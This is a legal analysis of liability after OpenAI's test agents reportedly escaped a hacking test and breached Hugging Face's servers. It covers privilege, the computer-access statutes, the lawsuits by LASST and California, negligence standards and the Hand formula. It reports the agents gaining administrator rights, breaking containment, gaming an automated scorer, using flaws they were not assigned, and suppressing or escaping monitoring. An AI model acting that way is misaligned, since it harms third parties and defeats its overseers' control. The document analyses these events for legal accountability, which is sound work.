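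Capital One, an American bank, failed in 2020 to withhold a report on its data breach from customers who had sued over the breach. Its law firm had hired the security company Mandiant to investigate, and Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers. In May, John Anderson, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia, ordered the bank to hand over the report, and District Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June. The bank lost because it could not show that it would not have obtained a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation.

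The details of the arrangement decided the matter. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for this kind of work, and the law firm's new agreement called for essentially the same services. The bank first paid for the work from a retainer that it had classed as a business expense, not a legal one. It then gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which made it look like an ordinary business document.

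Target had more success in 2015, in litigation over a breach of its customers' payment data. It had run two investigations, an ordinary one to understand and fix the problem and a separate one to help its lawyers advise on the lawsuits. A federal magistrate judge in Minnesota let it withhold most of the material from the lawyers' investigation. The two investigations must really be separate, however. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., rejected a similar claim by the law firm Clark Hill because the evidence did not show that a second, ordinary investigation had produced its own findings.

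A developer that wants to protect its lawyers' investigation should have outside counsel hire the experts for a distinct legal task, pay them from the legal budget and restrict who sees the results. Its engineers need a separate report for repairs, and the other side will probably obtain that report. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. A lawyer's memo about the alert of 27 June may stay secret, but the alert and the on-call team's advice that the run could continue do not become privileged because a lawyer later wrote about them.

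These rulings do not bind the California court hearing the state's suit, which has its own privilege rules, but they show that the argument is likely to depend on why a review was commissioned. OpenAI's review of its own response covers some of the topics that the outside researchers agreed not to examine, including who recognised the early signs. OpenAI has a reasonable case for withholding the review if its lawyers commissioned it to prepare for litigation, but the reasoning in the Capital One case favours disclosure if managers wanted it to help them run the company better.

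### Public statements and later improvements

Courts normally bar hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that it is true. However, they let an opponent use a party's own statements against it. California can therefore quote OpenAI's August admission that some early signs should have triggered a quicker response, but OpenAI usually can't use its own blog post to prove that it acted carefully. It would need witnesses, whom the state could cross-examine.

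California has already begun to use OpenAI's own statements against it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The outside researchers' report is harder to use this way because the researchers do not speak for OpenAI. But Pusateri has described it as a report that OpenAI commissioned and published, so the state could argue that the company adopted its findings.

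The law protects repairs more than statements. Federal evidence rules and section 1151 of California's Evidence Code generally bar a claimant from using precautions taken after an event to prove that the defendant was negligent beforehand. If a tenant falls on the stairs and the landlord then adds a handrail, the tenant cannot use the handrail to prove that the landlord was careless. Otherwise, the landlord would have a reason not to add one. This rule should cover OpenAI's decision to remove the package server and its new 30-minute limit for severe alerts.

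The protection has limits. If OpenAI claimed that it could not have monitored the agents' reasoning in July, the state could point to the monitoring OpenAI introduced soon afterwards. The rule also covers only measures taken after the event. OpenAI rebuilt the package server and blocked a weakness in it before restarting its tests on 7 July, days before the agents entered Hugging Face. The state can therefore use that repair to show what OpenAI already knew.

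OpenAI's statement that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach is harder to classify, because it describes a later improvement but also analyzes what went wrong. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether to admit such material. In 1986 one allowed evidence of tests that a helicopter manufacturer ran after a crash, while another excluded a police department's internal investigation of an officer as a remedial measure.

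California also wants a court order that would change how OpenAI works. A judge has to examine the company's current safeguards to decide whether an order is necessary, and OpenAI has every reason to argue that its improvements make one unnecessary. The state could then test how well those improvements work, starting with its allegation that a run in September continued for two hours after an alert.

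## Choosing the legal claim

A claimant suing under an anti-hacking statute must use these records to prove what somebody at the developer intended or knew, while one suing for negligence must prove that the developer did not take reasonable care. Lawyers generally expect negligence to be the main claim after a breach by an AI agent, yet neither of the California lawsuits over the Hugging Face attack includes it, largely because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant in a negligence case, has not sued.

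### Intent and knowledge in computer-access laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes hacking a federal crime and lets victims sue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set out the elements of the usual civil claim in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and obtained information from it. The claimant must show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

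Hugging Face could probably prove every element of the claim except intent. The agents had no permission, they copied private code, and cleaning up 41 servers very likely cost more than $5,000. But nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI did not connect them with the break-in until it was over.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), suggests a way around this. It points to a clause of the CFAA that covers recklessly causing damage, and argues that a company might meet it by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some route to the internet. Under this clause, however, recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally.

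Both cited precedents concern unintended damage, but their relevance is limited because the code was meant to enter other people's machines, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside a test. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers and done damage without further direction. In 2021 a federal court in Georgia let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that damaged cars.

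A claimant might instead argue willful blindness. The US Supreme Court held in 2011 that this requires a defendant to believe that a fact is very probably true and to take deliberate steps to avoid learning it, so carelessness or even recklessness is not enough. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), another law firm's advisory, treats an agent's wholly unanticipated behaviour as the hardest case for a prosecutor, but notes that ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change the analysis. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, and its staff had seen agents reach the internet in May. The on-call team's advice on 27 June to let the run continue could still have been an honest misjudgment, so a claimant would need documents showing that somebody chose not to investigate.

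In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order may lead to more prosecutions, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. British prosecutors would face a similar obstacle. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) points out that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires an intention to gain access, so carelessly releasing a dangerous system may not be a crime.

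California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA) is somewhat easier to use. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. The claimant has to prove knowledge rather than intent, and the wording on causing access suits a claim against a company whose agent gained the access. There is no $5,000 minimum, although only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue directly, and only after some damage or loss. Proving that the company knew may still be difficult. OpenAI staff knew in late May that agents were reaching the internet, but no published evidence shows that anyone there knew about the entry into Hugging Face while it was happening.

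### Amazon v. Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit decided its first major case on AI agents and hacking law on 4 August 2026 (5 August in some news reports). The court cancelled an injunction, issued by a trial judge in March, that barred Perplexity's AI assistant from Amazon's store. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant off the store. The assistant is part of Perplexity's web browser, Comet, and can shop on a user's behalf. It takes screenshots of the page on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions.

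The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorised access. The judges concluded that this means a person, and that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They found that the customer, who had an Amazon account and had asked for help with the shopping, had used the tool to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's directly. The court also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges, and it resolved doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. Amazon's CDAFA claim failed for the same reason. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court turned down a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place.

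The reasoning may help a company in Hugging Face's position. No customer was directing OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI ran both the models and the test, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI is the most obvious candidate for their user. The opinion also describes the CFAA's purpose as preventing intrusion into other people's computers, which is what happened at Hugging Face. Treating OpenAI as the user would establish who accessed the computers, but not whether the access was intentional. The Perplexity user wanted the assistant to open Amazon, whereas OpenAI had told its agents to use only a specified flaw.

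The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them. They did not decide whether a company might control an agent enough to count as the one gaining entry, and they left open claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). They were also only predicting who would win, and their reading of CDAFA does not bind California state courts, where both suits against OpenAI are pending.

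### What AB 316 removes

Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI alleged to have caused harm cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". For example, if a developer's agent deletes a hospital's records during a test, the developer cannot argue that the agent chose to do it and that nobody else is responsible.

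Developers can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that others share the blame, or that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. The foreseeability defence will often rely on the same facts as the barred defence that the agent acted alone, because a developer that calls an event unpredictable will point to how independently the agent acted. Judges will have to separate the two. They could, for example, hear evidence about what the developer could predict while giving no weight to the mere fact that the agent acted alone.

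AB 316 is most useful in a negligence case, where the claimant can focus on how OpenAI ran its test and the company cannot treat the agent as an independent wrongdoer. The statute does not create a new claim or supply a missing element of an existing one. If a claimant must prove that OpenAI knew of an intrusion, OpenAI can still deny that it knew. The statute also does not change the CFAA, which is federal law.

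### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, filed what appears to be the first suit over the Hugging Face attack. It sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and commercial arms, in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST says that, to its knowledge, no AI agent has hacked it. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to sue after Hugging Face indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

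LASST could not use CDAFA directly because it does not own the computers that the agents entered. It therefore relied on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Under the "unlawful" part of that law, a claimant can rely on a violation of another statute, in this case CDAFA. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's allegations that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face and that OpenAI employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

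The allegation about employees and officers matters more than the one about the agents. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST quotes reasoning in which some agents recognised that their conduct was "out of scope and unethical". If an agent is legally a tool, its reasoning cannot count as the company's knowledge. The reasoning could help to prove what OpenAI knew if staff read it at the time, but OpenAI was not monitoring it during the test.

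LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair, whether or not they broke CDAFA. It objects that OpenAI leaves others to bear the consequences of its decisions, and cites an open letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. This argument avoids the problem of proving knowledge, but "unfair" is a vague standard, and California courts have not settled on one test for it.

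LASST must first show that it has the right to sue, known as standing. Since 2004 the Unfair Competition Law has required private claimants to have lost money or property because of the unfair practice. LASST says its staff diverted "dozens of hours" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the attack, and that it gave three such briefings.

That may be enough in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let the California Medical Association sue the insurer Aetna after the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an Aetna policy. An organisation qualifies if it spends resources countering a practice that threatens its genuine, existing mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count, which could be a problem for a group whose mission is largely legal advocacy. OpenAI could also argue that the doctors' association was protecting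 its members from a policy that affected them, whereas LASST chose to comment on an attack on somebody else. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about diverted resources in 2024 under the stricter federal rules, so the choice of a state court probably matters too.

AB 316 may be less useful to LASST than the complaint suggests, because the statute concerns AI that allegedly caused harm "to the plaintiff". The agents harmed Hugging Face, and LASST's own harm came from its decision to respond.

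LASST seeks an injunction rather than damages, which the Unfair Competition Law does not offer private claimants. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing computers without authorisation, either directly or through its agents. That wording might not have prevented the July attack if OpenAI did not know about it, so LASST's request to bar unfair practices as well could matter more. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

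### California v. OpenAI

The state's own lawsuit, of 16 November, makes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. It does not depend on diverted staff time, because California's attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without showing that anybody lost money. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, named the same two OpenAI entities and 100 "Does", placeholders for defendants whom the state may identify later, but no executive.

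Part of the unfair competition claim concerns unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If the state relies on CDAFA for that part, it will have the same difficulty as LASST in proving knowledge. The other part concerns what OpenAI told the public. The state alleges that the company promised strict controls and constant oversight of its tests while ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

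Deception is probably easier to prove. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to mislead the public, even if the company did not mean to deceive anyone. The state can compare OpenAI's published statements with what its staff saw in May and June, without settling what an agent intended. But it will need specific statements by OpenAI about how it ran its tests, because courts tend to dismiss general assurances, such as a commitment to safety, as too vague to mislead.

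A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as blocking a road or fouling a town's air. In California it must affect a whole community or a considerable number of people, and a private person can sue over one only after suffering a special injury. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office's announcement of the suit, argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments". According to IBTimes UK, the state also argues that the danger that testing without proper safeguards creates for companies, public bodies and people online outweighs its usefulness to society.

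*People v. ConAgra* (2017) is the leading California case on what a defendant must know. Ten cities and counties sued paint makers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. A state appeals court upheld the finding of nuisance against three companies, but required proof that they had actually known of the hazard when they promoted the paint, not just that they should have known. The claimants could prove this indirectly, for example by showing what the industry had learned from trade associations and medical research. They did not have to trace each company's paint to particular houses.

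Under that test, the state cannot rely only on its claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", since foreseeability concerns what a company should have known. Its stronger allegation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026), is that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for years, and by late May its staff had seen agents on the internet. OpenAI can reply that it repaired the known weakness before restarting the tests in July and did not know that the rebuilt server had another. The outcome may depend on how broadly the judge defines the hazard, because OpenAI almost certainly knew that its agents might escape a test but may not have known that they could still escape the July tests.

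The state may also argue that *ConAgra* does not apply, because that test developed for companies that promoted a product other people then used, whereas OpenAI was running its own operation. Under California nuisance law, people can be liable for careless conduct in such cases, so a judge might accept a lower standard. OpenAI may argue that a series of intrusions into particular organisations does not interfere with any right of the general public. Courts elsewhere have resisted stretching nuisance in this way. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, partly because the case concerned the sale of a lawful product. *ConAgra* shows that California's courts are more receptive, though the hazard in that case was in a great many homes.

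### Treating agents like employees or wild animals

If an OpenAI employee had hacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would probably have to pay, however carefully it had hired and trained that employee. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, explains why this rule, called vicarious liability, does not now apply to AI agents. An AI system is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so it cannot commit a wrong for which its developer would be vicariously liable. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, likewise treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. OpenAI remains vicariously liable for its human staff, including any engineer who carelessly set up or supervised the test.

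Weil would change the law to give AI systems themselves duties. A developer would then be liable when its agent did wrong while carrying out an assigned task, but not when the agent pursued a goal it had picked up in training against the developer's wishes. Weil compares this to a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles a customer too roughly at the door but not for one who leaves the job to attack a romantic rival. On Weil's reading, OpenAI would be liable because the agents were pursuing the goal it had set for them, a high score.

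Evidence published since Weil wrote in July makes that reading less certain. Outside researchers found that most of the agents they examined were trying to outwit a supposed automated scorer. The agents may have been overzealous in doing the assigned task, or they may have been pursuing a goal of their own. The distinction would also excuse developers in some of the most worrying cases, since an agent with its own agenda may be more dangerous than one that cuts corners.

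Strict liability would avoid that problem, and Weil argues for it as well. The law already applies it to activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with explosives, dusting crops and keeping wild animals. Weil thinks that developing the most advanced AI belongs in this group. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment despite a written specification forbidding such behaviour and training meant to make them follow it. Bills in Rhode Island and New York take a related approach. They would make a developer liable, however careful it was, when its AI does something that would be a civil wrong for a human and no user or intermediary intended the act or was careless.

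The August disclosures weaken Weil's example, though not necessarily the general argument. OpenAI's admission about its monitors suggests that better precautions could have removed much of the risk. If so, ordinary negligence law can deal with the case. The Restatement (Second) of Torts also limits strict liability for dangerous activities to harm to people, land or physical property, so a company that had to replace stolen credentials might not qualify.

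Critics could add that hacking tests help developers find dangerous abilities before release, and that automatic liability would discourage such tests. But a developer that skipped the tests would still be liable under Weil's rule if its released model caused harm, so the rule might encourage safer testing. Strict liability would also spare claimants from proving what careful AI development looks like, which Weil considers the main difficulty in suing under current law. Courts could in principle adopt it without new legislation, but a judge would have to decide that a new and economically important activity is abnormally dangerous, and many judges would probably prefer to leave that to lawmakers.

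### Product liability

Manufacturers face strict liability for defective products. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. Product claims are a poor fit for breaches by a developer's own test agents. In California, strict liability applies to products that a company has placed on the market, and OpenAI had not released the research model that most of the agents ran on. Product liability also generally compensates people for injury or damaged property, so a business that only lost money will usually need another claim.

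The European Union's new Product Liability Directive removes the doubt about software by expressly covering it, including AI systems. Member states must apply the directive from 9 December 2026. If a state misses that deadline, claimants generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company until national law reflects it. The EU decided in July to postpone parts of its AI Act, but that is a separate law with its own timetable.

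A claimant under the directive must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would help claimants deal with the secrecy that makes negligence hard to prove against an AI developer.

However, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, or the loss or corruption of private data. Hugging Face could not use the directive, and neither could a customer whose records an agent copied without deleting or corrupting them. It also covers only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December, which excludes the July attack. The directive is better suited to a case in which a newly released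 agent wipes a family's photo archive while tidying a computer.

### Why lawyers expect negligence

Negligence has fewer of these gaps, and experts told The Indian Express that civil suits would most likely depend on it. The claimant does not have to show that anybody intended or knew of the intrusion, or that the AI was a product on the market. Courts already have ways to judge the conduct of the people who chose the test environment, switched off the filters and responded to the alerts, and AB 316 stops the company from blaming the agent instead.

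Negligence is less useful to the two claimants that have sued. LASST has no obvious injury of the kind that negligence law compensates. The state wants to change OpenAI's conduct, and its claims allow it to seek court orders, and civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, without proving an individual victim's loss. A company with clean-up costs would probably begin with negligence and add the computer-access laws in case the documents contained evidence of knowledge. American claimants often plead several claims together. Florida's suit over ChatGPT combines negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

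### The claims compared

| Claim | Who may bring it | State of mind | Loss needed? | Fit with a breach by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Victims with qualifying loss; federal prosecutors | Intentional access, even where recklessness covers the damage | Yes, usually $5,000 in a year for a civil claim | Poor unless someone meant the agent to break in |
| CDAFA | Owner or lessee of the computer or data; state prosecutors | Knowledge | Yes, some damage or loss for a civil claim | Better, since it covers causing access, but knowledge is hard to prove |
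| Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors; private claimants who lost money or property | None of its own, but a borrowed statute may require one | Not for the state | Good for misleading safety claims, less certain for the intrusion itself |
| Public nuisance | The state and local governments; private claimants with a special injury | Actual knowledge of the hazard under *ConAgra*, possibly less for a company's own operations | Not for a court order, though the interference must be substantial | Untested; depends on a wide public risk |
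| Vicarious liability for the agent | The injured party | Whatever the underlying wrong requires | Yes | Unavailable now, because an AI cannot commit a legal wrong |
| Strict liability for dangerous activity | The injured party | None | Yes, normally physical harm | Possible if a court or legislature extends it to AI |
| US product liability | People with injuries or damaged property | None | Yes | Poor for unreleased models |
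| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals only | None | Yes, of the listed kinds | Good for consumer agents, poor for attacks on companies |
| Negligence | The injured party | None, but the developer must have been careless | Yes, and purely financial loss may not qualify | Best general fit; depends on proving carelessness |

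## Proving that the developer was careless

A careless developer can still defeat a negligence claim if it owed the claimant no duty of care. Judges decide whether a duty existed. If it did, a jury normally decides whether the developer met it.

### Duty to people whose data a company holds

Courts have mostly faced the question of duty after outsiders stole personal data. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) concerned a hospital group that required its employees to hand over personal and financial details. Hackers allegedly took the records of all 62,000 current and former employees and used them to file false tax returns. The employees said UPMC had kept the records on an internet-connected system without proper encryption, firewalls or login checks. A trial judge dismissed their negligence claim, citing the risk of "hundreds of thousands of lawsuits" and the lack of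 an accepted standard of care for protecting data.

The Supreme Court revived the claim. It held that no new duty was needed, because people whose actions put others at risk must already take reasonable care, and UPMC had created a risk by collecting and storing the data. UPMC argued that criminals had caused the harm, but the court held that an outsider's crime does not end the duty if the company should have realised that its own conduct gave criminals an opportunity.

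The judges had to assume at that stage that the employees' allegations were true, so they did not decide whether UPMC had been careless. Courts in other states are free to disagree. Washington Legal Foundation (2019), a pro-business legal group, noted that the ruling could become an outlier, since intermediate appeals courts elsewhere had ruled the other way. Georgia's Supreme Court found no such duty in 2019, in a case where a state employee had accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet of personal data.

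Customers have already tried this kind of claim against an AI developer. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Mixpanel Face Class Action Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2025) describes a California resident's suit against OpenAI and Mixpanel after hackers obtained OpenAI users' names, email addresses and locations. The claimant argued that both companies had a common-law duty to safeguard the data.

### Duty to a platform with no connection to the developer

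Hugging Face had not entrusted its records to OpenAI. OpenAI was instead a customer of Hugging Face. A court would have to decide whether a developer owes a duty of care to any organisation that its agents might break into.

The reasoning in *Dittman* supports such a duty, and in one respect the case against a developer is easier. UPMC's employees had to explain why the company should be liable for what outside criminals did, whereas OpenAI ran the agents itself. The law has long required care towards strangers in comparable situations. For example, a farmer who burns stubble on a windy day owes a duty of care even to neighbours he has never met.

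California starts from the same idea. Section 1714 of its Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Judges can make exceptions for reasons of public policy, after considering factors such as how foreseeable the harm was, how closely it was connected with the defendant's conduct and how heavy a burden the duty would impose.

A developer's best argument for an exception is that the loss was purely financial. Unlike a stubble fire that damages a neighbour's house, an intrusion may leave every machine intact and cost the victim only staff time and consultants' fees. In 2019 California's Supreme Court refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak recover lost income through negligence claims, partly because it could see no sensible limit to the number of claimants. Hugging Face could answer that the agents entered its own servers, which distinguishes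 it from businesses that suffered only indirectly. No court has ruled on that argument in a case about an AI agent, so this duty is less settled than the duty to protect stored data.

### Custom and what rival developers do

Once a duty exists, the claimant must show what a reasonably careful developer would have done. In The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, calls the standard "a bit unwritten", because no AI agent had escaped a test and hacked strangers before.

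Courts will probably ask whether a developer used well-established safety practices, not whether it should have built so capable a model. Weil (2025) makes this prediction in *The Case for AI Liability* and gives the example of a crash in which the driver of a sport utility vehicle hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or the driver should have bought a lighter car. A claimant against OpenAI would therefore do better to attack particular choices, such as leaving the monitors off, than the decision to create an advanced hacking agent.

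The usual starting point is custom, meaning what others in the same business do. If every rival ran its tests the same way, that suggests the defendant was not careless, but does not prove it. In a case decided in 1932, two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, had lost coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. Other tugs on the route had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter, but these two had no working receivers. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand, of the federal appeals court in New York, held the owners liable because a reliable set cost little, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

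OpenAI's statement that every major AI lab faces the same problem is a defence based on custom. The intrusions at Anthropic and Meta support it, as does OpenAI's announcement that two outside testing companies had also let its models go beyond the intended boundaries. These incidents show that poor containment was common, but a common practice can still be unreasonable, as Hand held when he ruled against the tug owners.

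Comparing the developer with its rivals is also difficult in practice, because developers keep most details of their internal testing secret. Neither side may know what the custom was in early July 2026, and a claimant would need testimony from people who had run such tests elsewhere. Evidence that even one rival had sealed its hacking tests off from every outside connection would considerably weaken the developer's defence, because it would show that the precaution was practical.

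### Laws, published standards and a company's own promises

A plaintiff can show that the defendant broke a law instead of arguing about what reasonable care required. Under section 669 of California's Evidence Code, a court presumes that a defendant was careless if it violated a law, the violation caused the injury, the law aimed to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it protects. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The standard example is a driver who runs a red light and hits a pedestrian. The defendant can overcome the presumption by showing that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done.

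SB 53, California's frontier AI law, is the obvious law for a claimant to cite, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer ignored its own framework, a claimant could try to use that violation to establish a presumption of carelessness. The developer would answer that SB 53 aims to prevent catastrophes, not the kind of injury an ordinary break-in causes. That answer would probably defeat the presumption in a case like Hugging Face's.

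Published security standards are more flexible. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a voluntary Cybersecurity Framework for protecting systems and detecting and responding to attacks. It also publishes a detailed catalogue of controls, written mainly for federal systems. Two of the catalogue's basic principles are to block network traffic unless someone has approved it and to give users only the access their tasks require. An expert witness can cite such principles as evidence of what careful engineers already knew.

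OpenAI's test environment did not follow the second principle. Many of its research workloads shared one credential for the package server, and agents used it to set up their message board and later to gain administrator rights. OpenAI could reply that it removed the shared credential from new workloads before it restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of the test environment by another route, so this lapse may be good evidence of a careless culture but weak evidence about the attack itself.

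If criminals stole a model, the claimant would have a more specific standard. RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in 2024. The lowest should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal gangs and rogue insiders, and the fifth should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A claimant could ask why a company that warned of its model's dangers protected it only against amateurs. The company would answer that RAND's levels are recommendations that no law adopts. Because the levels concern theft, they are of little use in judging whether a developer should have stopped its own agents from escaping.

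A developer's own safety rules can also be evidence of carelessness. Courts generally let a jury see internal policies, but they do not treat a breach as automatic proof of carelessness, because that would give companies a reason to write weaker policies. Such rules can also help the developer. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before the release of models with "High" capability, but required safeguards during development only once a model reached the "Critical" level. OpenAI could therefore argue that its framework did not require product-style safeguards in an internal test of a model below "Critical". A claimant could reply that a company cannot define reasonable care for itself.

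The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites OpenAI's alleged assurances of constant oversight to argue that the company misled people. A negligence claimant could use the same statements to show that OpenAI understood the need for oversight, which would make it harder for the company to explain why nobody was watching the agents' reasoning. OpenAI would answer that a general assurance is weak evidence of which monitor should have covered which test.

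### Weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk

Reasonable care stops short of every possible precaution. In 1947 Judge Hand proposed a formula for deciding which precautions are required, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. An owner is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

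Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer could run its hacking tests on a fully sealed network for $20 million, and that an escape would cost its victims $100 million. If the chance of an escape is 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, and skipping the sealed network is defensible. If the company has reason to put the chance at 30%, the expected loss is $30 million, and skipping it is not defensible. The expected loss equals the cost of the sealed network when the chance is 20%. Suppose also that a monitor able to catch an escape in time would cost $2 million.

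| Chance of an escape | Expected loss | Skipping the $20 million sealed network | Skipping the $2 million monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 million | Defensible | Careless |
| 20% | $20 million | On the line | Careless |
| 30% | $30 million | Careless | Careless |

Developers therefore take the greatest legal risk when they leave out cheap precautions, since even a small risk of a breach is enough to require them. These calculations assume that each precaution removes the whole risk. If the sealed network only reduced the chance of an escape from 30% to 15%, it would cut expected losses by $15 million, and a developer could again defend not buying it.

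A California judge will ask the jury whether a reasonably careful person would have acted as the defendant did, and will not give it this equation. Nobody can put a reliable number on the chance that an agent escapes. The formula is still useful because it shows what each side has to argue about. The probability is the one that a careful company would have estimated beforehand, and it rises with every warning. The loss includes harm to anyone the agents might foreseeably reach. The burden includes the money a precaution would cost and the value of any test it would ruin.

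### The case that the July test was careless

The most obvious criticism is that OpenAI switched off its filters, and a paper on the test itself supports it. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal filters switched back on. The filters blocked the agent before it took any action in 88.2% of cases, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. Two OpenAI employees co-wrote the paper. In a commentary, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the software developer Voss (2026) predicts that anyone arguing negligence would rely on this result.

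The result is weaker than it looks, because filters that block hacking also defeat the purpose of a hacking test. Wang and colleagues turned the filters off in their own main experiments for the same reason. Under Hand's formula, the burden of keeping the filters on was the loss of nearly all of the test's value.

Monitors would not have spoiled the test, so their absence is harder to excuse. OpenAI says that by July it was already using such monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on a significant majority of its internal use of coding agents. It had not extended them to these tests. The parallel with the tugs is close, since the company already had a device that worked. OpenAI has admitted that its current monitors would have raised the alarm in time. Monitoring does have a cost, since OpenAI says it is now devoting significantly more computing power to it, but the company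 has not published a figure.

The strongest evidence of how likely an escape was comes from the weeks before the attack. On 26 June, the day before the alert that staff traced to ExploitGym, agents used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator rights on the package server. On 5 July incident responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody had taken over the server. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days later, still without monitors on the agents' reasoning. By then, a careful company should have assumed a much higher chance of escape than it would have in April.

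Other signs involved Hugging Face itself. In May, agents working on unrelated training tasks found Hugging Face credentials exposed online, and one agent used a credential to set up a web relay on the platform. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the July attack. The May incident would count against OpenAI only if staff knew about it at the time, or would have known if they had looked properly. The same is true of the state's allegation about Australian government data.

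The ExploitGym paper, which appeared in May, about two months before the attack, also bears on what OpenAI could foresee. Wang and colleagues gave each agent a particular flaw to exploit and then checked whether it had used that flaw. GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through other flaws, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview captured 226, 69 of them through other flaws. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw near the assigned one. In rarer cases it decided that the assigned flaw was useless and looked for an entirely new way in.

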